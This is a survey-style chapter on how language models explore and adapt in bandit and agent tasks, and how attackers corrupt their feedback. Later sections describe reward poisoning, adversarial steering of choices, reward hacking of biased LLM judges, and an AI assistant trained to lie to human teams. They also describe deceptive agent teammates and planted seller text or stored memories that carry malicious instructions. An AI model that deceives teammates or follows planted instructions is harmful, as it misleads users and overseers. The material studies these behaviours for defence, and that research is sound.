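A model that settles on one option and never retries the other can do very well until the rewards or rules change. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model played 100-round games with fixed rewards, 200 times per setting. When one option paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in 95% to 98% of rounds at the lowest temperature. They switched after only 1% to 10% of losses. This barely reduced their rewards. GPT-4.1 collected about 73 per game, compared with the 75 it would have earned on average by always choosing the better option.

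The same habit appeared when both options paid out 25% of the time, so favoring one gained nothing. In at least 90% of its games, each model chose one option in 80 or more of the 100 rounds, while people split their choices about evenly. Because the rewards were fixed, this experiment can't show how the models respond to a change, but Garivier and Moulines proved that any policy that does this well in a stable game must do badly under some pattern of change.

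Raising the temperature did not produce useful exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins. Its rewards fell from 74 to 50, partly because about 2% of its answers were invalid.

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026), the same three researchers, Wang, Ward and Zhang, then changed which option won more often during the game. The player picks one of two planets, E or V, in each of 250 rounds and wins or loses 100 coins. At first E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In later stretches, either both win 50% of the time or V wins 80% and E 20%. A stretch ends once the player has made the right choice in seven of the last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds at the latest. In the fixed version the stretches follow a set cycle, and in the random version the next stretch is chosen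 at random. Each model played 200 games of each version.

| Player | Order of stretches | Switches after a loss | Perseveration (rounds) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
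| Gemini-3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| People (reference data) | | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Choosing by coin toss would win 125 rounds on average, because the two options' chances of winning always add up to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell below that in both versions and GPT-5.2 in one.

A simple rule that repeats the last choice after a win and switches after a loss would beat every player in the table. It wins and stays 80% of the time when it is on the better planet, and loses and leaves 80% of the time when it is on the worse one. From the second round after any change, it is on the better planet in 80% of rounds, and by a rough calculation it wins 147 of 250. It uses only the last result, so stale context can't affect its choices.

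Such a rule does unusually well in this game because the better planet changes every 7 to 16 rounds. If one planet stayed better for thousands of rounds, the rule would win only 68% of them, while a player who always chose that planet would win 80%. The models' reluctance to switch would be sensible if changes were rare, but it is a mistake in this game. The mistake is hard to excuse because the instructions mentioned that the better planet could change several times.

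Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning formula to each player's choices to explain the slow switching. The formula keeps an estimate of each option's value between −1 and 1 and moves it part of the way towards each new result. After a loss, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimate moves about 3% of the way, GPT-5.2's about 11%, Gemini-3's 26% and a person's 76%. Starting from 0.8, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimate falls below zero after about 20 losses in a row, GPT-5.2's after five, Gemini-3's after two and a person's after one.

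By this account, Gemini-3 learns from losses reasonably well but turns small differences into firm choices. If one option leads by 0.3, the formula predicts that Gemini-3 will choose it more than 90% of the time and a person about 60%. The three researchers conclude that the remedy depends on the model. Prompting a model to explain what each loss implies might help one that ignores losses, while one that commits too firmly might need to evaluate the other option in every round. They say the fitted numbers describe behaviour, and a second formula gives quite different values. Under that formula, for example, Gemini-3's estimate moves only about 15% of the way after a loss.

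They found it notable that the random order made the models more persistent but also raised their winnings. Part of this probably comes from their measure of perseveration, which counts how long a player stays with the option that was best in the last uneven stretch. In the random order, that option is best again a quarter of the time, and staying with it is then correct but still counts as perseveration.

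Results from other reversal experiments are more varied. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that in some games language models got the first choice after a switch wrong and then recovered at once, as some people did. In other games, both models and people recovered slowly. The paper sorted the games by whether the choice after the first error was right, so one group was bound to show fast recovery. The results still show that a model can sometimes infer a change from a single error.

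*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model meant to stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. In each of 32 runs, the better and worse options swapped once. Centaur shifted away from the old option only weakly, by amounts that varied greatly between runs, and in some runs it didn't shift. A model that mostly repeats earlier choices can still predict people's next choice fairly well in such a task, so good predictions of human behaviour are no evidence that a model adapts.

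In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), neither o1-preview nor DeepSeek's reasoning model scored reliably above chance on the harder version of a reversal task. In another task, GPT-4o repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss, so it missed a larger pattern in the rewards. Slow switching is therefore common but not universal among language models.

### Tools that stop working without notice

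In the reversal games, a loss may be bad luck rather than a sign that the rewards have changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) removes this ambiguity. An agent schedules meetings over 90 turns, choosing among three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at any time, and the others always return a failure message. The working group changes after turns 15, 40 and 65, but the tools' names and descriptions stay the same.

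After turn 40, each of the 16 runs per model splits into three copies. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the tools that worked at the beginning of the run work again. In the third, a group of tools that has never worked before becomes the working group. All copies share the same history, so any difference between them comes from the change. The table shows the share of the next 25 turns in which the agent completed its task.

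| Model | No change | Return to the first group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

An agent that keeps using the last group that worked and tries another after a failure would fail at most twice before finding the right one. If it did everything else correctly, it would complete at least 23 of the 25 turns, or 92%. None of the four models reached 92% with the new group.

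GPT-5.5 came closest by calling several groups in the same turn. Only about a quarter of its calls went to the group that now worked, but one success per turn is enough to complete the task. The extra calls give nearly full feedback but take more time and computing. The grocer can't do this because each customer sees only one offer.

Ye then added the simple rule to the prompt, telling the agent to reuse the tool that last succeeded and switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so shares of 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 0.30. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models hardly improved (0.13 to 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.32). An owner can therefore correct some models with one sentence, but has to test whether it works for the model in use.

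The wording of the tool descriptions also affected how widely the agents searched. When the descriptions presented the groups as competing providers rather than as parts of one service, the agents called fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. In one setting, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups to calling about one. This helped only if the agent settled on the group that worked, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite settled on a wrong one.

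### Rules the agent has to discover

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on invented jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each case, the agent reads a set of figures and picks one of four actions, from mild to drastic. The agent has to work out a hidden rule that determines which figures matter and how. Partway through, without announcement, a new figure replaces one that mattered, and another figure starts to count in the opposite direction.

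Before each batch of cases, the agent may invent test cases and see what each action would earn in them. Picking actions at random scores 0 on average, and perfect play scores 100. The table lists the five best of eight models. The last column is a score out of 100 for how well the agent identified what had changed.

| Model | Score | Different test cases | Identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
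| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67 | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 23 | 10 |

Two of the eight models never got far above chance. The other six lost 27 points on average in the first batch after the change. They regained some of those points, but in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their own earlier levels.

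The average score over all models was 6.2 points higher in matched episodes without a change. This difference understates the harm from the change, because the average includes the batches before the change and the models that had learned little. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14.7 points higher without the change. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same with and without it, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in its accuracy when the rule changed.

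Forced exploration didn't help here. When Wang and colleagues required tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. In the shop, showing tea always provides information about tea, but an agent in this benchmark has to invent a case that would turn out differently under the old and new rules. Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing such cases is the agents' main weakness, although they did not measure how informative the tests were.

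Wang and colleagues also tested stale context directly. Normally, the finished cases disappear from the prompt and only the scores remain. When the cases were left in, scores rose by 9.4 points on average, so the old evidence helped most models more than it hurt them. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse. It cut back its own testing the most, and Wang and colleagues think it relied on cases from before the change without rechecking them.

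The agents had to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36% of the episodes where they could be compared, and in 66% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were better at noticing that a new figure mattered than that the effect of a familiar one had reversed. In 18% of episodes they identified the replacement in full and missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4%. A shop's agent with this weakness might notice that the weather had begun to affect tea sales, but not that a discount which used to attract customers now put them off.

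Such results are difficult to interpret without matched episodes. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had agents collect keys on a grid while conditions changed every 25 steps, hazards spread, some moves failed and some squares looked different from what they were. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini-3 models succeeded in 26% to 50% of games, but all these difficulties were present at once, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from change. One of the changes, a decline in the agent's own abilities, came at step 100, well after the average successful game had ended. Tests of one difficulty at a time used only five games per setting.

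### What a warning is worth

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much a warning like the wholesaler's email helps agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

The researchers first had GPT-5.5 solve each task and identified an assumption its solution relied on, for example that it could write files to a certain folder. They then made that assumption false, perhaps by locking the folder. They kept the altered task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

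On 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% on the original tasks to 53% on the altered ones. On two other sets, it fell from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40%. A model's success rate on the original tasks was a poor predictor of its rate on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 95% of the originals and 62% of the altered tasks, while Kimi-2.6 solved 93% and 75%. Singh and colleagues picked changes that would break a working plan, so the size of these drops is weak evidence of how often an ordinary software update would break one.

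Adding a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond, helped the models recover 72% of the lost performance on average, with a range of 59% to 82%. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 50% and rose to 71.5% with the description would have recovered about 72% of its loss. The descriptions were always true, and the models had no reason to doubt them.

Warnings helped even though some agents usually noticed that something had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both did so in about 80% of their attempts, according to an automated judge based on GPT-5.5 itself. GPT-5.5 changed its plan in 78% of all attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47%. The weaker agents more often repeated a failed command or gave up early. An alarm that only reports a change would do little for such an agent, whereas a message that names the cause would spare it the diagnosis.

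These agents started after the change, so their prompts contained no outdated results. The outdated assumption came from their training, so deleting old rounds from the prompt would not remove it. More reasoning helped some of them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 42% of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 62% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adapt. Ordinary training raised its success rate on the original tasks from 36% to 57%, but on altered tasks only from 7% to 11%. When half of the training tasks were altered, success on altered tasks rose to between 28% and 29%. It reached 38% when the model also had to label each step as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with altered tasks transferred poorly to a harder set, where the model solved only 5% of altered tasks.

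### The distance from a game to a shop

These games change much more often than most businesses do. The reversal game changes every 7 to 16 rounds, whereas the shop in the earlier sections faces one change in 10,000. A model that switches too slowly in the game could still switch too quickly in the shop, where most bad days are due to chance. Testing this would require long periods without a change, in which false alarms lose money. Ye's copies without a change come closest, but they last at most 50 turns, and tools in that test never fail by chance.

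Short games also avoid the problem of memory, since the whole history fits in the prompt, as it does in Ye's runs. A service that runs for months has to summarise or delete old results, and Park and colleagues found that summarising could make GPT-4 fail where it had otherwise succeeded. None of these studies tested a model on a history as long as the shop's.

These games also contain no liars, so an agent can't go wrong by being too trusting. The games reward agents for treating a run of bad results as a real change and switching quickly, which is the behaviour a dishonest coffee roaster would exploit. A more suspicious model would do worse in these games and might also accuse honest sources, as Qwen2.5-72B did in Nik Khah's game.

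Results for particular models become outdated quickly. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, both in the October 2026 results from *AdaExploreBench*, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. The two OpenAI models it tested, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, scored 10 and 48 at identifying the change. Such a large difference within one family suggests that stronger models will adapt better. But even the best model in the benchmark did not fully recover, although each test case showed the result of every action, which is far clearer evidence than the grocer gets.

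Names such as "planet E" and "planet V" give a language model nothing to reason about. This prevents the model's knowledge of the world from confounding the results, but it also excludes the knowledge that might justify using a language model at all.

### Small algorithms as rivals

Decisions that depend only on numbers can also be made by programs that are far cheaper to run than a language model. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploitation tests, language models had to pick the best option from existing data. All of them did worse than a simple linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the data, even when the true relationship was not a straight line. Reasoning models were the most promising but were often too slow or expensive for practical use. Summaries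 and calculation tools substantially improved the other models on problems of medium difficulty, but those models still did worse than the regression.

Berdica and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that choose directly. In one of their simulated film tasks, the reward followed a complicated numerical rule. A language model that picked films itself had a regret of 347, compared with 297 for picking at random. When the model only estimated rewards and an algorithm made the choice, regret fell to 150, about the same as for Thompson sampling (153), which uses no language model. These results come from five runs each with small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

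Language models did better when the options had meaning. Harris and Slivkins found that the models help to explore very large sets of options by suggesting promising candidates. A grocer with 20,000 products can't try each one at the checkout, but a model could suggest 20 to suit a customer's basket, and a bandit algorithm could choose among them. Berdica and colleagues found that their adviser had an advantage on text-based rewards, but this is less certain because a language model had set the rewards in one of those film tasks, which may have favoured the adviser.

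Berdica and colleagues recommend a language model when the reward clearly requires a judgement about meaning. When it's unclear whether it does, they suggest first running LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths. If its accuracy levels off close to the language model's, the language model isn't worth its price. LinUCB learned faster with short embeddings but reached a lower final accuracy. Fast learning might matter more under drift, because the algorithm has to relearn after every change, but Berdica and colleagues kept their rewards fixed and so didn't test this.

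Most comparisons of this kind did not test language models against standard algorithms. Exceptions are the early tests of GPT models by De Curtò and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. The 2026 experiments with real changes compared language models with people, with each other or with versions of the same task without a change. They left out algorithms designed for drift, such as sliding-window UCB and DAL. The calculation for the planet game suggests that even a one-line rule can be a strong baseline when the options are only labels. A fair test of the language model's advantage would give the model and a numerical algorithm the same sales figures and the wholesaler's email, with a person or program converting the email into a restart signal for the algorithm.

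## Experiments in which someone tampers with the feedback

In the drift experiments, every result the models received was true. Other researchers have tested models with deliberately false information, which came from the source that reports the rewards, an attacker who alters them, a teammate, or a document the model reads.

### Telling a liar from a real change

Nik Khah built an eight-round game in which one option pays a point and the other pays nothing. A source reports the results. For the first four rounds, the payouts stay fixed and the reports are true. After that, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. If both happen, the reversals cancel out and the reports look as if nothing had changed.

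A typical verified record is "Round 5 - actual result: 0 points. Source 7 had reported 0 points." The report matches the result, and under the rules a source that starts lying lies in every later round. This source is therefore honest, and if the reports have reversed, the payouts must have swapped.

Nik Khah generated 64 versions of the game and wrote each in four styles. The table shows how often three models gave the right verdict when the prompt included the record. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

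| What happened after round 4 | Right verdict | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Honest | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped | Honest | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Source lied | Lying | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Payouts swapped and source lied | Lying | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

Qwen 72B's rate of false accusations was 38% when nothing had changed and 58% when the payouts had swapped. Before the run, Nik Khah had predicted a rate of 35% for the swapped payouts.

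Several controls help to explain these errors. Without the record, Qwen 72B blamed the source every time the reports reversed and 19% of the time when they didn't. Always blaming the source for a reversal would give the right answer in exactly half of all cases. With the record, Qwen 72B was right in 76%, so it did use the evidence. It also scored perfectly when nothing had changed and the prompt stated the answer, so the errors weren't simply a failure to read the prompt.

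Irrelevant details affected the models' verdicts on honest sources. Qwen 72B's accuracy on these sources was 33 to 35 percentage points lower when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's was 21 to 32 points lower when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest". Neither the round nor the letter changed accuracy on liars by more than 3.5 points. The round and the letter had varied together in the first set of games, so Nik Khah reversed the letters and ran the models again to separate their effects. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B cleared 81% of honest sources if the history read like sports commentary, but fewer than 40% if it read like the minutes of a meeting.

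Nik Khah discounts some of the error rates under rules fixed before the run. One rule requires a model to score at least 90% when the prompt states the answer. Where the payouts had swapped, Qwen 72B scored 89% and Llama 74%, so the 58% and Llama's 48% don't count. Another rule excludes Llama's 26% error rate when nothing had changed, because Llama did slightly worse with both the answer and the record than with the record alone. The 38% counts, as do Qwen 32B's error rates of 16% and 24%. The rules didn't specify whether they applied to each situation or to a model's average, and on the more lenient reading all the figures count.

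Apart from the one-letter answers, the main limit is that all three are open models from 2024. Models lean towards suspicion only in some settings. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 judged written statements and interviews, and their lean towards "truthful" or "lying" depended heavily on the material and the theory of deception guiding them.

### What the false accusations would mean in use

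Suppose a marketplace receives reports from 1,000 sources, 50 of which (5%) lie, and checks them using a model with the error rate Qwen 72B has when nothing has changed. The model would catch all 50 liars, but it would also accuse 361 of the 950 honest sources. Only 50 of its 411 accusations, about 12%, would be correct. That share would be 72% if half of all sources lied and less than 3% if one in 100 did.

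The model's acquittals are much more useful. In this example it clears 589 sources, all of them honest, so the marketplace would need to investigate only the other 411. But when the evidence is as simple as Nik Khah's record, a program can compare the two numbers and make no mistakes. A language model might be useful if the evidence were letters or invoices, but this experiment didn't test that.

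Nik Khah also used the same histories in separate prompts that asked which of two new options gave a reward. Even where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they accepted its report about the new options more than 80% of the time. A shop would therefore need a separate program to act on the model's identification of a liar.

### Training a learner to expect false rewards

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a model to choose well despite false rewards. The model is an in-context policy, but a very small transformer that reads only numbers. In each of 500 rounds, it chooses among five options whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. In 40% of rounds, an attacker who has seen the choice and the true reward changes the reward before the model receives it.

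The attacker is also a program, and it learns which changes do the most damage. In adversarial training, the transformer learns to use falsified records to identify the option that is actually best, while many such attackers adapt as the transformer improves.

The table shows regret, measured in true rewards. Choosing at random would have a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this learner | Random tampering |
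|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training cut the damage from a trained attacker by more than half and reduced performance only slightly when nobody attacked. Sasnauskas and colleagues think the transformer learns what normal games look like, so implausible rewards lose their influence. For example, a reward of −1 would be very unlikely in these games unless someone had altered it. The training gave no advantage against random tampering.

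The adversarially trained transformer also failed against a more capable attacker that could adapt to the learner's earlier choices. The transformer's regret rose to 88.1, close to Thompson sampling's 90.2 under the same attack. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but regret without an attack was then about 21. The method also requires knowing the best option in every training game. When the training data gave the second-best option instead 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

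A learner trained to disregard odd results might also disregard a real fall in tea sales. This experiment can't show whether it would, because the true rewards never changed during a game.

An attacker can also steer a language model's choices without changing how often each option gives a reward. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a 100-round game in which the model chose between two planets. The attacker was trained to make the model visit one particular planet. It decided in which rounds each planet would give a reward, but each planet had to give exactly 25 rewards.

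| Model | Visits to that planet without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

These models are old, but the newer ones in the reversal games were also slow to leave an option after losses. A no-regret guarantee wouldn't prevent this kind of steering. Each planet gives a reward 25 times, so a learner that always visits the attacker's planet has zero regret. The learner may lose little even when the steering fully serves someone else, such as a coffee roaster who profits each time the coffee offer is shown.

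### When a language model awards the reward

If a language model turns customers' reviews into rewards, an attacker can change the rewards by changing the reviews. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that stylistic changes that kept the meaning could raise a model's scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. The noise averages out over many reviews but the bias remains, so a learner that maximises the score comes to favour whatever the judge overrates.

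This bias fits the definition of corruption, so we can estimate its size. One to two points is 12.5% to 25% of the range of a nine-point scale. If the roaster could inflate coffee's score by that much in every round, the total corruption over 10,000 rounds would be 1,250 to 2,500. For the shop, the guarantee for Tsallis-INF stops being useful at a total of about 260.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained on a judge's scores picked up its faults, and a jury of judges passed on the doubts its members shared. Faults tied to the form of an answer spread beyond the training questions, while those tied to one particular answer did not. Everitt and colleagues propose consulting several sources, but this requires a majority of honest ones, and judges with a common bias can all be wrong at once.

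Rewards can become inflated without an attacker. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents systematically score their own past work too highly. The agent stores a wrong solution with a high score and later retrieves it as a good example.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems in which an optimiser exploited a biased judge until fixed checks outside the model contained the problem. The grocer could similarly take sales and refunds directly from the till and use the judge only for complaints that the till can't record.

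### Liars in the team

A teammate can mislead a group by giving bad advice, even if the group later learns the true result. In Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues' *Learning to Lie* (2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team then saw the right answer and scored the points it had given to those who got it right.

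For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it used a model of the student team's trust to decide when to lie. This model was based on psychological theory in one version and was a neural network trained on data from people in the other. The network-based attacker reduced scores significantly (p < 0.01), but the theory-based attacker's effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The students gradually stopped trusting the assistant, but much of the harm to their scores had already occurred.

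Musaffar and colleagues then replayed the games with a language model dividing the points. The model was given the current answers, the students' chat and a record of who had been right in earlier rounds. All four models tested scored significantly lower during the attack. Scores fell the most for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but these had also started with the highest scores. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 still did slightly better than the students.

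The study compares the first 10 rounds with the last 15. It doesn't include an assistant that became less accurate at random, so part of the fall may come from losing a useful adviser. Both attackers were designed to do harm, but the network-based one did significantly more, which is better evidence that the timing of the lies matters.

One liar can also mislead a group made up only of language models. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence discussed a story and then voted on what had happened. Without a deceiver, a majority voted correctly in 72.5% of 360 runs. With one deceptive member, the share fell to 14.2%, even when the deceiver's vote was excluded.

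A team of agents needs to identify both a bad teammate and what it is doing wrong. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents based on GPT-5.4-mini made soup together in a video game. One of them sometimes broke its promises, took over other agents' work or left ingredients in inconvenient places. For each type of behaviour, the others eventually blamed it in at least 88% of episodes. Misplacing ingredients reduced the number of soups most, but the others named the agent and described this problem in the same message in only 31% of episodes.

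Heo and colleagues also told the agents to look for whoever was causing problems. This helped in the hardest case, but when all four agents were cooperating, it reduced the number of soups the team made by 37.5%. False accusations did similar harm in Nik Khah's game.

A system can instead base trust on checked answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests trust weights based on each agent's accuracy, either in a warm-up period or on a random 20% of later questions. The later checks matter for an assistant like Musaffar's, which starts honest and then lies. The warm-up formula squares accuracy, so the assistant's 75% accuracy while honest would give it a weight of about 0.56. If that weight then stayed fixed, the assistant would keep the same influence while it lied.

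### Planted text that honest feedback fails to correct

Seller-written text can mislead an agent even when all the later feedback is true. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-5.1 a biased document, such as a seller's description of a financial product. Each agent made a plan, looked up facts with its tools and revised the plan over several rounds. The tools returned accurate information and could supply evidence against the seller's claims.

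The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the biases. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third only 7% of the rest. Out of 100 planted biases, about 44 would remain after all three rounds.

Zang and colleagues tested whether later rounds do worse because the easy cases are gone by blocking correction in one round at a time. Blocking it in the first round raised the attack's success rate by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. They also introduced the same attack text at different times, always followed by the same number of feedback rounds. The attack succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the text arrived before the first plan and in 29.9% when it arrived after the third round. The text therefore did more harm when it could shape the initial plan, an effect they call initialization anchoring.

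The agent's own earlier reasoning helped preserve the bias. When the agent could see only the task and the previous round, the manipulation's success rate fell from 43.5% to 30.7%. Counterevidence had a larger effect, with a success rate of 18.3% when the agent received all that was available and 58.8% when it received none. When agents had to search for evidence themselves, they often failed to find facts that their tools could have supplied.

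These findings suggest a defence in which a small model rewrites the history after each round as a list of completed and remaining steps, tool calls and evidence, leaving out the agent's reasons and tentative conclusions. In a preliminary test on one type of agent, this reduced the success rate of a stronger attack from 82% to 35%. When the attacker had no access to the agent while preparing the text, the rate fell from 73% to 28%. Without any attack, the agent reached the seller's preferred conclusion about 6% of the time, so the defence removed much of the effect but not all.

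This method discards old opinions but keeps the evidence from old rounds, whereas a sliding window discards old rounds entirely. The method could also help under drift if the evidence includes dates, but nobody has tested it there.

Planted text can also affect later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested agents that store information between sessions, using 155 tasks and five memory systems. All five systems could store malicious instructions from one session and retrieve them in a later one, although the effects varied widely. Starting with an empty prompt doesn't protect such an agent, because it can still retrieve the instructions from memory.

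### Which attacks a corruption budget can describe

A corruption budget can describe false sales figures, but not a false email that doesn't change those figures. The table applies the corruption budget to the attacks in this section.

| What the attacker changes | Corruption of the rewards |
|---|---|
| Reported rewards (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | About 120 in 500 rounds |
| The timing of rewards, with equal totals (Zhang and colleagues) | About 60 in 100 rounds, compared with random payouts at the same rate |
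| The style of reviews scored by a model | Up to 2,500 in 10,000 rounds in the shop example |
| A teammate's answers (Musaffar and colleagues) | 0 |
| A document or a stored memory | 0 |
| The names of the options | 0 |

Even where the budget applies, the theory may not help. With C = 120 and five options, corruption adds 600 to BARBAR's bound, in a game of only 500 rounds. The bound also assumes that the attacker acts before the learner chooses, whereas Sasnauskas and colleagues' attacker acts afterwards. Robust Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms they tested, takes the amount of corruption as a setting. It did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling with the correct value of 120, and better only when they lowered the setting to 0.5.

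The last row of the table comes from *Semantic Bandits* (2026), in which each of three options gave a fixed reward. Changing only the options' names moved language models from nearly the best possible choices to nearly the worst. A numerical algorithm would be unaffected because it doesn't use the names. A seller who can name a product could therefore influence a language model without altering any sales data.

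Xia and colleagues count the rounds with an altered prompt. This count is also an incomplete measure of tampering, because a single false email can affect every later round if it stays in the agent's memory.

Attacks on text leave the rewards accurate, so forced exploration can expose a false email, though not falsified sales figures. An owner worried about both should use a numerical algorithm to evaluate the test showings and check some of the sales against an independent record.

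## Simulations in which the decisions change the environment

In most of the experiments so far, an option's reward did not depend on the model's earlier choices. Testing a feedback loop requires an environment in which those choices affect later rewards.

### Why a fixed table of rewards is not enough

Suppose coffee always sells to 30% of the grocer's customers. Tea sells to 40% if the shop showed coffee in the previous round, but to only 20% if it showed tea, because regular customers still have plenty at home. A shop that alternates between the two records 40% for tea and 30% for coffee. Anyone who treated these rates as fixed would predict 4,000 sales in 10,000 rounds from always showing tea. The shop would actually make about 2,000, compared with about 3,500 from alternating.

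*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) makes the same objection to testing recommender systems on historical logs. A log records people's responses to what an earlier system showed them, and the new system's recommendations can't change those responses.

In a simulation, the environment responds to each decision. Researchers can also return to an earlier round, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them calculate policy regret, which they couldn't do in a real shop. But they have to assume how customers, sellers or traders react.

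### Traders who share a model

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts. A market maker quotes the prices at which everyone can trade, with a fixed 0.5% gap between the buying and selling prices.

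After each round, the price changes by δ × (purchases − sales) / (number of traders). The constant δ represents market depth. It is low in a deep market, so orders move the price much less than the same orders would in a thin market.

Each simulated market contained only one language model, and the researchers ran every condition with five random seeds. Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily for all three models as language-model traders replaced noise traders. The table shows markets without noise traders.

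| Model | Units ordered per unit of mispricing | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing kept the price closest to the true value. The improvements are relative to random trading, a low standard. A simple program that buys below the estimated value and sells above it would probably have improved on random trading too, but the simulation did not include one.

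Ross and colleagues report no results for different market depths, but their price rule implies that depth matters. Suppose every trader orders 1.5 units per unit of mispricing and the price is 20 too low. With δ = 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 in one round. With δ = 1, the price overshoots by 10. With δ = 1.5, it overshoots by 25, more than the original error, and the error keeps growing each round. Traders who all react alike could therefore destabilise a thin market even with accurate information, until they ran out of cash or stock.

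A separate test compared the orders that seven models placed in 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders that the mispricing explained, then correlated what remained for each pair of models. The correlations were stronger between models that scored higher on general benchmarks, whether or not the same company had made them. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

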